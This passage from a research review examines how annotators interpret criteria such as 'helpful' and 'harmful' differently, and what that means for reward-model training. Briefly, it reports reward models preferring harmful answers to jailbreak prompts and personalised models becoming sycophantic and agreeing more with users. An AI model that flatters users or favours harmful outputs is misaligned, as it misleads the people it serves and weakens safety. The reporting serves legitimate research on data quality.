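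The Borda count has some merit, because it favours outputs that few people rank low, and Y is everyone's first or second choice. But Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that it gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60 falsely ranked Z above Y, the averages would be 60 for X, 50 for Z and 40 for Y, and X would win.

### What pooled choices cannot recover

A developer might prefer to rank outputs by how much good they do on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chat system that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The few who need the grant would benefit greatly from reading about it. A choice shows which answer someone prefers but not by how much, so training on such choices teaches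 the system to mention the grant less often.

They also proved that pooling still produces the ranking by average value if annotators' departures from the average are independent across outputs and follow the same reasonably well-behaved distribution for each output. Ordinary carelessness may nearly meet these conditions, but a difference in interpretation does not, because it raises the ratings of one kind of output and lowers those of another.

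In general, no method can recover the average ranking from pooled choices alone, because pools with opposite average rankings can produce the same choices. If every annotator chooses X 52 per cent of the time, the average difference in scores is 0.08 in favour of X. The 60/40 mixture also chooses X 52 per cent of the time, but its average difference is 0.6 × 1.39 − 0.4 × 2.20 = −0.05, in favour of Y. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved the general result for annotators who always choose the output they value more. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) extends it to annotators whose choices are partly random, and concludes that a method needs some information about the annotators.

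Some mixed populations fit a Bradley-Terry model, and *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites recent work on the exact conditions. It also mentions a practical obstacle: platforms with huge numbers of comparisons may still have few from any one user. Even with enough comparisons from each user, averaging the two groups' scores assumes that a one-unit difference means the same in both, which is the assumption of metric invariance.

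### Learning a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should estimate a distribution of scores for each output instead of a single number. One version estimates a mean and a variance, and the other estimates a probability for each of several fixed score levels. In the first version,

chance of choosing A over B = Φ((mean of A − mean of B) / √(variance of A + variance of B))

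where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The variance represents disagreement from hidden context, so it need not shrink as data accumulate.

The first test used artificial outputs numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an output's value was its number. At 0.8 and above, a hidden variable made the value either twice the number or zero, with equal probability. An output at 0.9 is therefore worth 0.9 on average but wins only half its comparisons, while an output at 0.7 wins 80 per cent. Ordinary training closely followed the win rates and so undervalued the outputs above 0.8. The distributional models gave those outputs a wide spread of possible values, which correctly marked them as contested.

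The larger experiment used HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. For half of the pairs of answers, raters had chosen the more helpful and honest one, and for the other half the more harmless one. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, without including the raters' instructions in the models' input. They tested each model on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chat system give a harmful answer, and counted how often it scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

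| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Score levels, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

"Cautious" means ranking answers by the first percentile of their score distribution, so an answer that scores badly under either instruction ranks low. The improvement came from this ranking method. Without it, the two distributional models preferred the harmful answer more often (30.5 and 32.1 per cent) than the ordinary model did.

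The researchers also calculated the share of variation in scores that the outputs themselves explain. For the mean-and-variance model, it was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but 0.53 on the two combined. For the other version, the corresponding values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Mixing the criteria lowered the share in both models. But the other version's value on the harmlessness data alone was also 0.53, so no fixed value shows that a dataset mixes criteria.

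The raters in this experiment received different instructions, and the researchers knew who received which. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that annotators who interpret a single instruction differently could create the same hidden context without any record of it. Their method could flag the outputs on which such annotators disagree, but a wide spread doesn't show why.

### Inconsistent annotators are a separate problem

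Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should first ask whether the responses they pool are preferences. They distinguish four types of response and illustrate them with PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers on a scale up to 100. They found 44 cases in which one person gave the same answer to the same prompt ratings at least 15 points apart.

| Type | What lies behind the rating | Example | Cases |
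|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion | The same reply to "Hello" gets 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A judgment formed on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer on whether Kanye is a good role model gets 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | A failure of the measurement process | An answer that only repeats the question gets 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps an unsettled one | Agreement with a political statement gets 63 and 85 | 1 |

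They recommend excluding or downweighting non-attitudes, eliciting constructed preferences more carefully, and repairing the instrument or screening annotators when artefacts appear. Only genuine preferences should serve as an ordinary training signal. The distinction is useful, but the counts are weak evidence of how common each type is, because the researchers selected the cases for being inconsistent and classified them by their own reading of the content. For instance, they reasoned that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, which would explain why all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar content were classified as non-attitudes.

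Differences in how annotators read an item are hard to place in this scheme. Ghafouri and colleagues treat them as a fault of the instrument, but the four artefacts they found looked like inattention or confusion about the task. They acknowledge that consistency checks cannot detect non-invariance. Detecting it requires tests of differential item functioning, factor analysis across groups, or interviews, and their experiments include none of these.

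This matters for their two best-known figures. According to the abstract, filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6 per cent of prompts and shifts average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Neither figure measures a failure of invariance. Both come from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026).

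Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or child harm. For each annotator, they divided the variance of that person's ratings within a theme by the variance of their ratings for randomly chosen prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. The overall average lies about midway between the two, so dropping either half would move it by only about 6.6 points.

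They simulated panels of five annotators and labelled a prompt harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. The label changed for 17 prompts when they drew panels only from the more consistent half of annotators, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. If all 150 prompts were included, 17 is 11 per cent, and the appendix on the simulation does not show how they calculated the 18.6 per cent. Labels also change easily in this dataset because Li and colleagues aimed to take almost two-thirds of the prompts from the middle of the harm range.

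The measure of consistency is open to question because Li and colleagues wrote prompts at many levels of harm, so one theme can contain both mild and severe requests. Someone who rates everything about child harm at 95 counts as very consistent, while someone who rates a worried parent's question lower than a predator's has a higher variance and counts as less consistent. These two people may interpret "harmful" differently, one going by the topic and the other by the likely consequences, but nobody has tested this.

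Ghafouri and colleagues anticipate several objections. One is that richer models of noise, with separate parameters for each annotator, could absorb the inconsistencies. They accept that such models exist, but reply that an answer with no opinion behind it needs different treatment from one that depends on the wording, and that the inconsistency leans towards permissive ratings. Another objection is that careless annotators explain the results. They answer that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with wording and content. They think the cost depends on study design, and estimate that repeating 5 per cent of the items adds 5 per cent to the budget. Finally, Ghafouri and colleagues expect people's judgments to remain important in safety training, personalisation and evaluation, even if developers come to rely less on human feedback.

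They argue less successfully against the view that current practice works well enough. They reply, correctly, that systematic errors need not average out, but they leave open whether filtering annotators would improve a reward model. They also concede that the scale of the problem is uncertain. In their main table for PRISM, 20 per cent of similar pairs are classified as inconsistent, but the figure is 55 per cent in a robustness check that uses the same similarity threshold and a much larger pool.

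### Why choices cannot separate meaning from value

Suppose a developer knows exactly who made each choice, and every annotator is perfectly consistent. The developer sees that one group usually chooses the informative output X and the other the sympathetic output Y. The second group's choices have at least two explanations:

| Explanation | How the second group reads "helpful" | What it thinks users need most | Chance of choosing X |
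|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in meaning | Emotionally supportive | Information | 10% |
| Difference in value | Whatever serves the user best | Support | 10% |

In the first row, these annotators agree with the other group about what users need but answered a different question. In the second row, they answered the same question but disagree with the other group about what users need. They reward sympathy in both cases, so the two explanations can predict the same choice for every possible pair of outputs.

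In the earlier regression of choices on features, an annotator's weight on facts depends on how far their reading of the criterion includes facts and on how much they value facts. In the simplest case, it is the product of the two. A weight of 0.2 can mean that facts count for little in the annotator's reading (0.2 × 1) or that they count fully but the annotator cares little about them (1 × 0.2). We can estimate only this product from the choices. More comparisons make the estimate more precise, repeated comparisons show whether it is stable, and annotator identifiers show whose it is, but none of these separates the two factors.

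Rewording the question can help only if the two explanations predict different answers to the new wording. If the developer asks "Which answer is more informative?", both groups should choose X under either explanation, because the question no longer asks what users need. If the developer asks which answer would do the user most good, all things considered, the second group should switch to X if it had only read "helpful" differently, and stay with Y if it values support more. This assumes that people follow the new wording. Asking them what they had in mind also provides evidence beyond their choices. Jefferson similarly needed a separate measure of familiarity to interpret the label "conservative".

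The distinction changes what a developer should do. If the groups disagree about what users need, the 52 per cent for X describes a divided population, and how much weight to give the minority is a question of fairness. If the groups answered different questions, the 52 per cent combines those answers and doesn't measure support for anything. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore suggest personalised systems for the first case and a better instrument for the second. Many real cases will fall between these two, since someone may read "helpful" as supportive because they think support is what matters.

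### What studies of disagreement show about meaning

Researchers have documented much disagreement among annotators, but most studies record ratings without asking how annotators understood the criterion. In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues fixed the ends of the scale with examples, a question about the weather in Seattle at 0 and a request for help with child trafficking at 100. They told annotators to place everything else according to their own values and judgment. The examples probably make annotators use the numbers more similarly, but they don't define "harmful" for the cases in between.

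Features linked to psychological or social harm were associated with lower ratings, other things being equal. Li and colleagues infer that people give more weight to immediate, tangible dangers, but people who take "harmful" to mean physically dangerous would produce the same ratings.

Annotators' traits explained only 2.3 per cent of the variance in the ratings, or 6.9 per cent when the model included interactions between traits. People may still read "harmful" differently, because those differences need not follow age, sex or party. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, similarly found that no trait had a clear effect by itself in two datasets of harmful language, though a few mattered in combination with features of the text. In one dataset, for example, hateful words affected older annotators' ratings of offensiveness more than younger annotators' ratings. Older annotators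 may take "offensive" to be about vocabulary, or they may mind those words more.

Annotators who share an interpretation and a set of values can still disagree because they know different things. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) collected about 40,000 ratings of 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Asian people. Three annotators from the group mentioned and three from outside it rated whether each post would be toxic *to the target group*, and the two sides disagreed on 27.5 per cent of posts. To answer, outsiders had to guess at reactions that members could judge from their own.

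Some of the 27.5 per cent must also be due to chance. If 70 per cent of people on each side would call a post toxic, two panels of three will still reach different majority verdicts 34 per cent of the time. The ratings did differ significantly between the sides, but not always in the same direction. Outsiders gave lower toxicity ratings than members to posts about Asian people, and higher ones to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. For posts about Black people, this is the reverse of what Sachdeva and colleagues found in the hate speech corpus, where Black annotators were the more sensitive group. The two studies used different posts and questions, so they do not contradict each other, but neither pattern can serve as a general correction.

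Zhang and colleagues come closer to explaining why annotators disagree. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39 per cent of the pairs in one of their datasets and 24 per cent in the other. Three of the researchers read samples of these pairs and assigned reasons for the disagreement. Length was the most common, at 38 and 44 per cent, and underspecified tasks accounted for 20 and 22 per cent. By underspecified tasks they mean ambiguous requests from the user, such as "Pretend you are a postgresql server", not ambiguous criteria. The researchers inferred these reasons from the texts and agreed on them only moderately. An annotator who prefers the shorter answer may think that being helpful includes being brief, or may just like short answers.

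Annotators' own comments are the closest thing to direct evidence of what they mean by their ratings. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, had 637 people rate the harm in 1,000 AI-generated images, shown with their prompts. The annotators left 5,372 optional comments. Some counted poor image quality as harm. One took a distorted face as a sign of pain, whereas another wrote of a different image that it was "not harmful at all" and that the man's face was just a bit distorted. Others judged the prompt, despite instructions to prioritise the image.

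Wang and colleagues also asked annotators both how harmful they found the image and how harmful others would find it, where most studies ask only one question. On a scale from 0 to 4, Black annotators rated harm to themselves 0.39 points higher on average than white annotators did, but harm to others only 0.19 points higher. If the form had just asked "How harmful is this image?", the gap between the groups would have depended on whom each annotator had in mind.

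The comments show that people apply "harmful" to different things, which ratings alone could not have revealed. They don't show how many people understand the word in each way, because annotators commented on only 16.8 per cent of the images they rated, and a third of annotators never commented.

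## Collecting and combining ratings when a criterion is read in several ways

Existing ratings often can't show whether annotators interpret "helpful" differently or want different things from an answer. A developer who has not yet collected ratings can plan for both possibilities, mostly before anyone rates the main set of outputs.

### One shared definition or each annotator's own view

Before writing instructions, the developer has to decide whether annotators should apply one definition or report their own view. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call these the prescriptive and descriptive paradigms. A company that enforces a content policy needs prescriptive annotation because its labels have to follow the policy. Descriptive annotation works like a survey, so it suits a researcher studying how opinions about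 hate speech vary.

Prescriptive annotation doesn't record the annotators' own opinions, so the labels don't show who would object to the rule. Somebody also has to choose the definition, and because no guideline covers every case, annotators still have to use some judgment of their own. Descriptive annotation has no correct label to check against, so a careless rating looks the same as a minority opinion. Representing a population may also take dozens or hundreds of annotators per output, and a majority vote then discards the variety they were recruited to capture. Röttger and colleagues argue that most language datasets neither apply one rule consistently nor record a range of views that anyone can interpret.

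To illustrate the difference, they randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups, which labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not:

| Instruction | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply the criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

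Like Krippendorff's alpha, kappa corrects for chance agreement, which was about two-thirds here. The short definition did no better than asking for personal feelings, so a developer who adds one sentence explaining "helpful" should not expect much from it. People could apply the detailed guidelines consistently, but a kappa of 0.78 does not show that the guidelines capture what anyone outside the study means by "hateful".

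### Finding out what annotators mean

A small pilot can expose different readings before the developer pays for thousands of ratings. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) used about 50 samples to find ambiguities and revised the guidelines before five people labelled each sample in the main round. All five gave different labels only about 1 per cent of the time. The paper takes this as evidence that unclear guidelines did not cause the remaining disagreement, but the low rate doesn't show that, because if three annotators read a rule one way and two read it another, they will split three to two and never give five different labels.

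It is better to ask people for their reasons, because they can choose the same label for different reasons. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences according to whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. Two months later, they judged whether the labels and reasons, including their own, were valid, without knowing who had written them. An annotator who rejects their own earlier label probably made a mistake, while one who stands by it when the others reject it may read the task differently.

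The same procedure would work for "helpful". One annotator might give the reason "it reassures the user". A second annotator may agree that the answer is reassuring but deny that this makes it helpful. Their disagreement would show that they read "helpful" differently, which no rating would show.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, propose a model for analysing these second-round judgments. It estimates how much of the variation in whether people accept a label comes from the item, the labeller, the judge and the particular pair of labeller and judge. If nearly all of it comes from the items, some cases are just hard, and one shared definition is plausible. If certain pairs accept each other's labels more often than the other three sources predict, they probably share a reading of the criterion. In a related analysis of the same data, departures from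 the consensus label varied more between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the log-odds scale) than between annotators (0.30). The annotator figure is very uncertain because there were only four annotators. The task was also logical inference, which probably leaves less room for personal readings than helpfulness does.

People can't always explain their own decisions, so their reasons need checking against their labels. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) estimates each annotator's implicit policy from labels alone. Software records which of 483 concepts, such as ammunition, each text contains, and a simple model learns which concepts lead that annotator to call a text unsafe. These models predicted the labels of language-model annotators with more than 80 per cent accuracy. They can show that two annotators treat drugs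 differently, but, like the regression of choices on features, they can't separate a difference in meaning from a difference in value. Oesterling and colleagues call the boundary between ambiguity and value differences blurry, because clarifying a policy often requires a value judgment.

The pilot should also contain anchor outputs that everyone rates, much as survey respondents all rate the same vignettes. Anchors are most useful if raters would rank them differently under each likely reading of the criterion, for example an accurate but cold answer, a kind but empty one, and a list of steps with no explanation. If the groups rank them in different orders, differences in severity alone can't be the reason.

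Finally, the developer can split the broad criterion into narrower items, an approach researchers call multi-attribute rating. For "helpful", raters could judge separately whether the answer is correct, complete, easy to act on and reassuring. Keeping the overall item as well is useful because the analyst can then see which of these qualities each group rewards when it rates an answer "helpful".

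### What the extra ratings cost

Suppose a developer has 200 outputs and 10 annotators from each of two groups. If all 20 annotators rate every output on the overall item alone, the developer collects 200 × 20 = 4,000 ratings. Adding four narrow items raises the total to 20,000.

Five times as many ratings need not cost five times as much, because reading an output usually takes longer than rating it. The table assumes 60 seconds to read an output, 10 seconds per rating and pay of £12 an hour:

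| Design | Ratings | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall item only | 4,000 | 78 | £933 |
| Five items after one reading | 20,000 | 122 | £1,467 |
| Five items, with a fresh reading for each | 20,000 | 389 | £4,667 |
| Five items on 40 outputs, overall item on the rest | 4,640 | 37 | £443 |

The 4,000 overall ratings already show whether the groups differ in severity or rank the outputs differently. The other 16,000 make further tests possible:

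- The analyst can compare the groups on each narrow item. If they agree about which answers are correct and which are reassuring but not about which are helpful, the disagreement concerns the broad word or the importance of its parts.
- Regressing the overall rating on the narrow ones, separately for each group, shows how much weight each group gives to each quality. Because the predictors are the annotators' own ratings, this also separates people who see less information in an answer from people who see it and don't reward it.
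- If the narrow items are supposed to indicate one construct, the analyst can average each group's ratings of each output and test loadings, intercepts and residual variances across groups. Both groups rate the same outputs, so the model should let the residuals of each item covary between them, as in the comparison of one set of people at two times.

The last test may fail for a harmless reason. A one-factor model of "helpful" can be wrong for every rater, because an answer can be correct without being reassuring.

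Rating more outputs does not make up for having few annotators. If severity has a standard deviation of 0.8 points within each group, the difference between two groups of 10 has a standard error of about 0.36, however many outputs they rate. A difference in average severity below roughly 0.75 points could be due to chance in who signed up. The design can show that these 20 people differ, but it gives only weak evidence about the populations they came from.

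A subset of the outputs is enough to run all the tests above, though with less precision. In the table's design with the fewest ratings, all 20 annotators rate 40 outputs on all five items, and four annotators, two from each group, rate each of the other 160 outputs on the overall item. The 40 common outputs link all the annotators. Asking everyone to repeat the overall rating for 10 of these outputs a week later adds 200 ratings and helps identify people with no stable opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend varying the wording of equivalent items, which can reveal preferences that people form on the spot.

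### Rewriting the instruction

If annotators read the criterion differently and the developer knows which reading it needs, the natural fix is to write clearer instructions. An analysis cited in *Thomson* (2026) found at least one flaw, such as an ambiguous definition or an unclear rating scale, in 77 per cent of the human-evaluation guidelines from major language-processing venues.

*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes a procedure for repairing definitions. It finds labels on which language models disagree, asks an expert targeted questions about them, and has a language model rewrite the definition from the answers. The model may take rules only from those answers and must leave open anything the expert did not settle. This saves the expert's time and prevents the model from inventing rules, but it also turns one person's reading into the definition, so annotators who then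 agree with one another are agreeing to follow that reading.

Rubrics, which set out criteria and the points to award for each, carry the same risk. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three students of Korean language and literature used a 100-point rubric to grade six student essays and 24 written by language models. The models' essays had higher totals, which the paper attributes to what the rubric rewards rather than to better writing in every respect. The sample is tiny, but the effect follows from how points are added up. A rubric that gave 40 points for structure and 10 for originality would favour tidy essays even if every reader thought originality mattered more. *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for evaluating outputs with rubrics, leaves it to the rubric's author to ensure that the criteria match the construct, and does not certify that they do.

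According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), detailed rubrics help with reasoning tasks but hurt with coding tasks when they introduce irrelevant criteria. The survey also reports that language models judging safety change their verdicts after minor changes in a rubric's wording, even when the behaviour they are judging has not changed.

Training and interface design can influence annotators as well as instructions. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) found that both changed the preferences people expressed in sequential decision tasks while the underlying reward stayed fixed. This influence is useful if the developer wants everyone to apply one rule, but in a descriptive dataset it would distort the opinions the developer set out to record.

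### Adjusting for severity

Severity adjustment suits annotators who rank outputs in the same order but score them higher or lower than one another. A Rasch model, or a simpler regression, can estimate each annotator's severity and remove it from the scores. Kennedy and colleagues compared their hate speech corpus with five earlier datasets and found that none of the five had adjusted for severity.

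How much the adjustment helps depends on the design. When all 20 annotators rate every output, their severities shift all the averages equally, so adjusting for severity doesn't change the ranking. In the cheapest design above, a different set of four people may rate each of the remaining outputs. With the same spread of severity and a residual standard deviation of 1, the average of four ratings is typically off by about 0.64 points before adjustment and 0.5 after.

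The most relevant recent evidence gives reason for caution about adjusting for rater severity. In Sachdeva and Boudol's study of nine language models, a single severity for each model did not describe the models well. Adjusting for severity can also remove a judgment worth keeping. If members of a group mostly rate comments about that group, and find them more insulting than other people would, the statistical model may treat part of what they noticed as a personal tendency to rate severely.

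### Keeping a separate score for each narrow criterion

Groups that agree on the narrow criteria but weight them differently don't need separate definitions. The developer can train one reward model for each criterion and combine the scores with explicit weights. Suppose output X scores 6 for information and 3 for support, while Y scores 4 and 6. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, X leads by 5.1 to 4.6. With equal weights, Y leads by 5.0 to 4.5. The order still depends on the weights, but others can now see and dispute them, whereas in pooled data the weighting depends on whom the developer happened to recruit.

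The jailbreak results in the previous section support this treatment, since the reward model trained only on harmlessness choices preferred harmful answers far less often than the one trained on both criteria. But it predicted helpfulness poorly, so a developer would need both scores.

Raters who score several criteria may not judge each one separately. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) found that language models acting as judges tend to give similar scores on every criterion, even when an output is clearly weaker on some. Judging each criterion independently can reduce the problem, but it costs more. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) compared joint and separate rating in four language models, with 30 samples per condition, and found significant differences for many criteria. Human annotators may also let their scores run together, so it may be worth paying for a fresh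 reading for each criterion. If two narrow scores are almost perfectly correlated, the developer should check whether annotators distinguish the two criteria.

### Reward models for groups or individuals

When people understand the criterion alike and still want different answers, the developer can give each person or group its own scoring function. Most individuals supply too few choices to train a whole reward model, so *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) learns several base functions from everyone and only a few coefficients for each person:

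score for user u = w_u1 × r1(output) + w_u2 × r2(output) + …

All users share the functions r1, r2 and so on. The software estimates a new user's weights from that user's choices between answers.

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the best test with real people in *PRISM-X*. They fine-tuned a personalised model on ratings that people had given two years earlier for the PRISM dataset, and a second model on the same ratings pooled across everyone. Then 530 of the original participants, from 52 countries, returned to talk to both models, a generic model, and a model given a description of the user in its prompt, without knowing which was which. Both fine-tuned models beat the other two, but personalised training was only marginally better than pooled training.

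People may still want different things despite the small margin. PRISM had only about 46 ratings per person, and tastes may have changed in two years. Kirk and colleagues also point out that people with different preferences tend to ask different questions, so a pooled model can learn to match its answers to the question without knowing who asked it. Still, the result gives developers little reason to expect large gains from data of this size.

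There are drawbacks too. Fine-tuning made the models more sycophantic, a trait that people rewarded in short conversations. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) trained individual reward models on three datasets. On two of them, the models predicted preferences better but lost some of their reasoning and safety performance. On the third, which left little room for personalisation, neither changed much. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 13 language models and found that personalisation made them bring in irrelevant personal details, give a narrower range of answers and agree more with the user. Asking the models to reflect on their answers removed only the superficial problems.

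A personalised model can also reproduce an annotator's misunderstanding of the task. Oesterling and colleagues describe annotators who are asked to label only the AI's response but label the whole conversation. They may mark an exchange unsafe because the user asked for help with a bomb, even though the AI refused. A reward model fitted to one such annotator's labels could predict them very accurately and learn to penalise refusals. Accuracy on held-out labels would not reveal the error, because those labels contain it too. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) offers a more demanding test, in which both answers are of high general quality but only one meets the particular user's requirements. It can show that a reward model has learned what a user wants, provided the stated requirements are right.

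Group-specific models need less data from each person, but they assume that members of a group give similar ratings. In PluriHarms, annotators' traits explained very little of the variance in harm ratings, so a separate model for each age group or political party would miss most of the disagreement.

### When no single score is justified

If the pilot finds two stable standards and the developer has no good reason to prefer either, the dataset should include separate scores for each standard and the number of annotators who used it, but no combined ranking.

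A range can be the only fair summary even without distinct groups. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven language models label the same 3,000 tweets under 12 task designs that a researcher could reasonably have chosen. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ran from 14.5 to 53.0 per cent. The usual 95 per cent margin of error for a sample of that size is 1.7 percentage points either way, but including the choice of model and design raised it to 17.7 points. One small model often labelled the same tweet inconsistently, so a better selection of models might give a narrower range.

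The makers of a dataset can withhold a single score more easily than the developer of a chat system, which still has to answer its users. If the developer drops every contested pair from training, the system's behaviour on those questions will depend on what it learned from the rest of its training. When the readings differ as much as giving information and giving support, the system could instead ask the user which one they want.

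### How the layout of the task changes the labels

Human annotators' labels also depend on how the form presents the task. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 annotators to five layouts for labelling the same 3,000 tweets. All five layouts used the same definitions of hate speech and offensive language.

| Layout | Offensive | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
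| A: both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B: two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| C: two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D: all tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| E: all tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Layout A, which needs the fewest clicks and is probably the most common, gave the lowest share of both labels. Annotators may have ticked one box and moved on, or seeing the options side by side may have made them think more about the distinction. Kern and colleagues could not separate these explanations, partly because they had no version of A with the boxes in reverse order. In D and E, each label was less frequent when it came in the second pass, possibly because annotators were tired.

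They then trained a separate BERT model, a small language model common in text classification, on the labels from each layout. For offensive language, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on offensive and on other tweets) ranged from 0.772 with layout A to 0.802 with C. Krippendorff's alpha between the models' predictions was 0.90 for layouts C and D, but 0.68 for A and B. Some of these differences probably arose because different people labelled the tweets in each layout, but nobody ran the same layout twice, so we can't tell how much. No layout was clearly best, so Kern and colleagues suggest using several in one dataset.

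Layout affects language models' labels differently from people's. In the study by Reiter and colleagues, repeated runs of one model under one design had a median kappa of 0.91, but agreement between designs was 0.76. Asking for both labels together reduced the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6.0 percentage points, but increased the share that language models called offensive by 2.7 points. A pretest with people therefore cannot show which layout is safe for a model. Reiter and colleagues did not train anything on the models' labels, so it is unclear how far these differences would carry over to a reward model.

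When groups are compared, the effect of different layouts can look like non-invariance. If American annotators used layout A and British annotators used layout E, a seven-point gap in offensive language could appear even if both groups read the definition the same way. Giving everyone the same layout removes that problem only if the groups react to it in the same way. Analysts can check whether they do by randomly assigning layouts within each group.

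### What the documentation should state

Other researchers can test invariance only if the developer releases the individual ratings and describes how annotators produced them. The documentation should state:

- whether annotators applied one definition or reported their own view, with the full instructions, examples and training, and any changes during collection;
- the exact wording, answer options and order of all items, with screenshots of each layout and a record of who saw which;
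- every rating with an annotator identifier and a time, including "don't know" answers and repeated ratings;
- how the developer assigned outputs to annotators, and which outputs everyone rated;
- how the developer recruited and paid annotators, and the background variables it collected;
- which annotators or ratings the developer removed, and by what rule, with the removed ratings included if possible;
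- annotators' explanations of the criterion and the reasons they gave for their ratings.

For labels from language models, Reiter and colleagues would add the model and its version, the prompt, the task structure, whether outputs came one at a time or in batches, any request for confidence scores, the temperature (which controls randomness) and the date.

*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators of prescriptive datasets also record which guideline they relied on for each label. Two people may both mark an answer as harmful, one under a rule about medical advice and the other under a rule about insults. This record lets a later researcher see that their agreement was accidental.

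Detailed background information can make annotators identifiable, especially in small groups. Random identifiers and broad age bands reduce that risk and still allow the main comparisons. Kern and colleagues released all their individual labels with the annotators' demographic information, which let Reiter and colleagues reanalyse 44,900 human ratings three years later.
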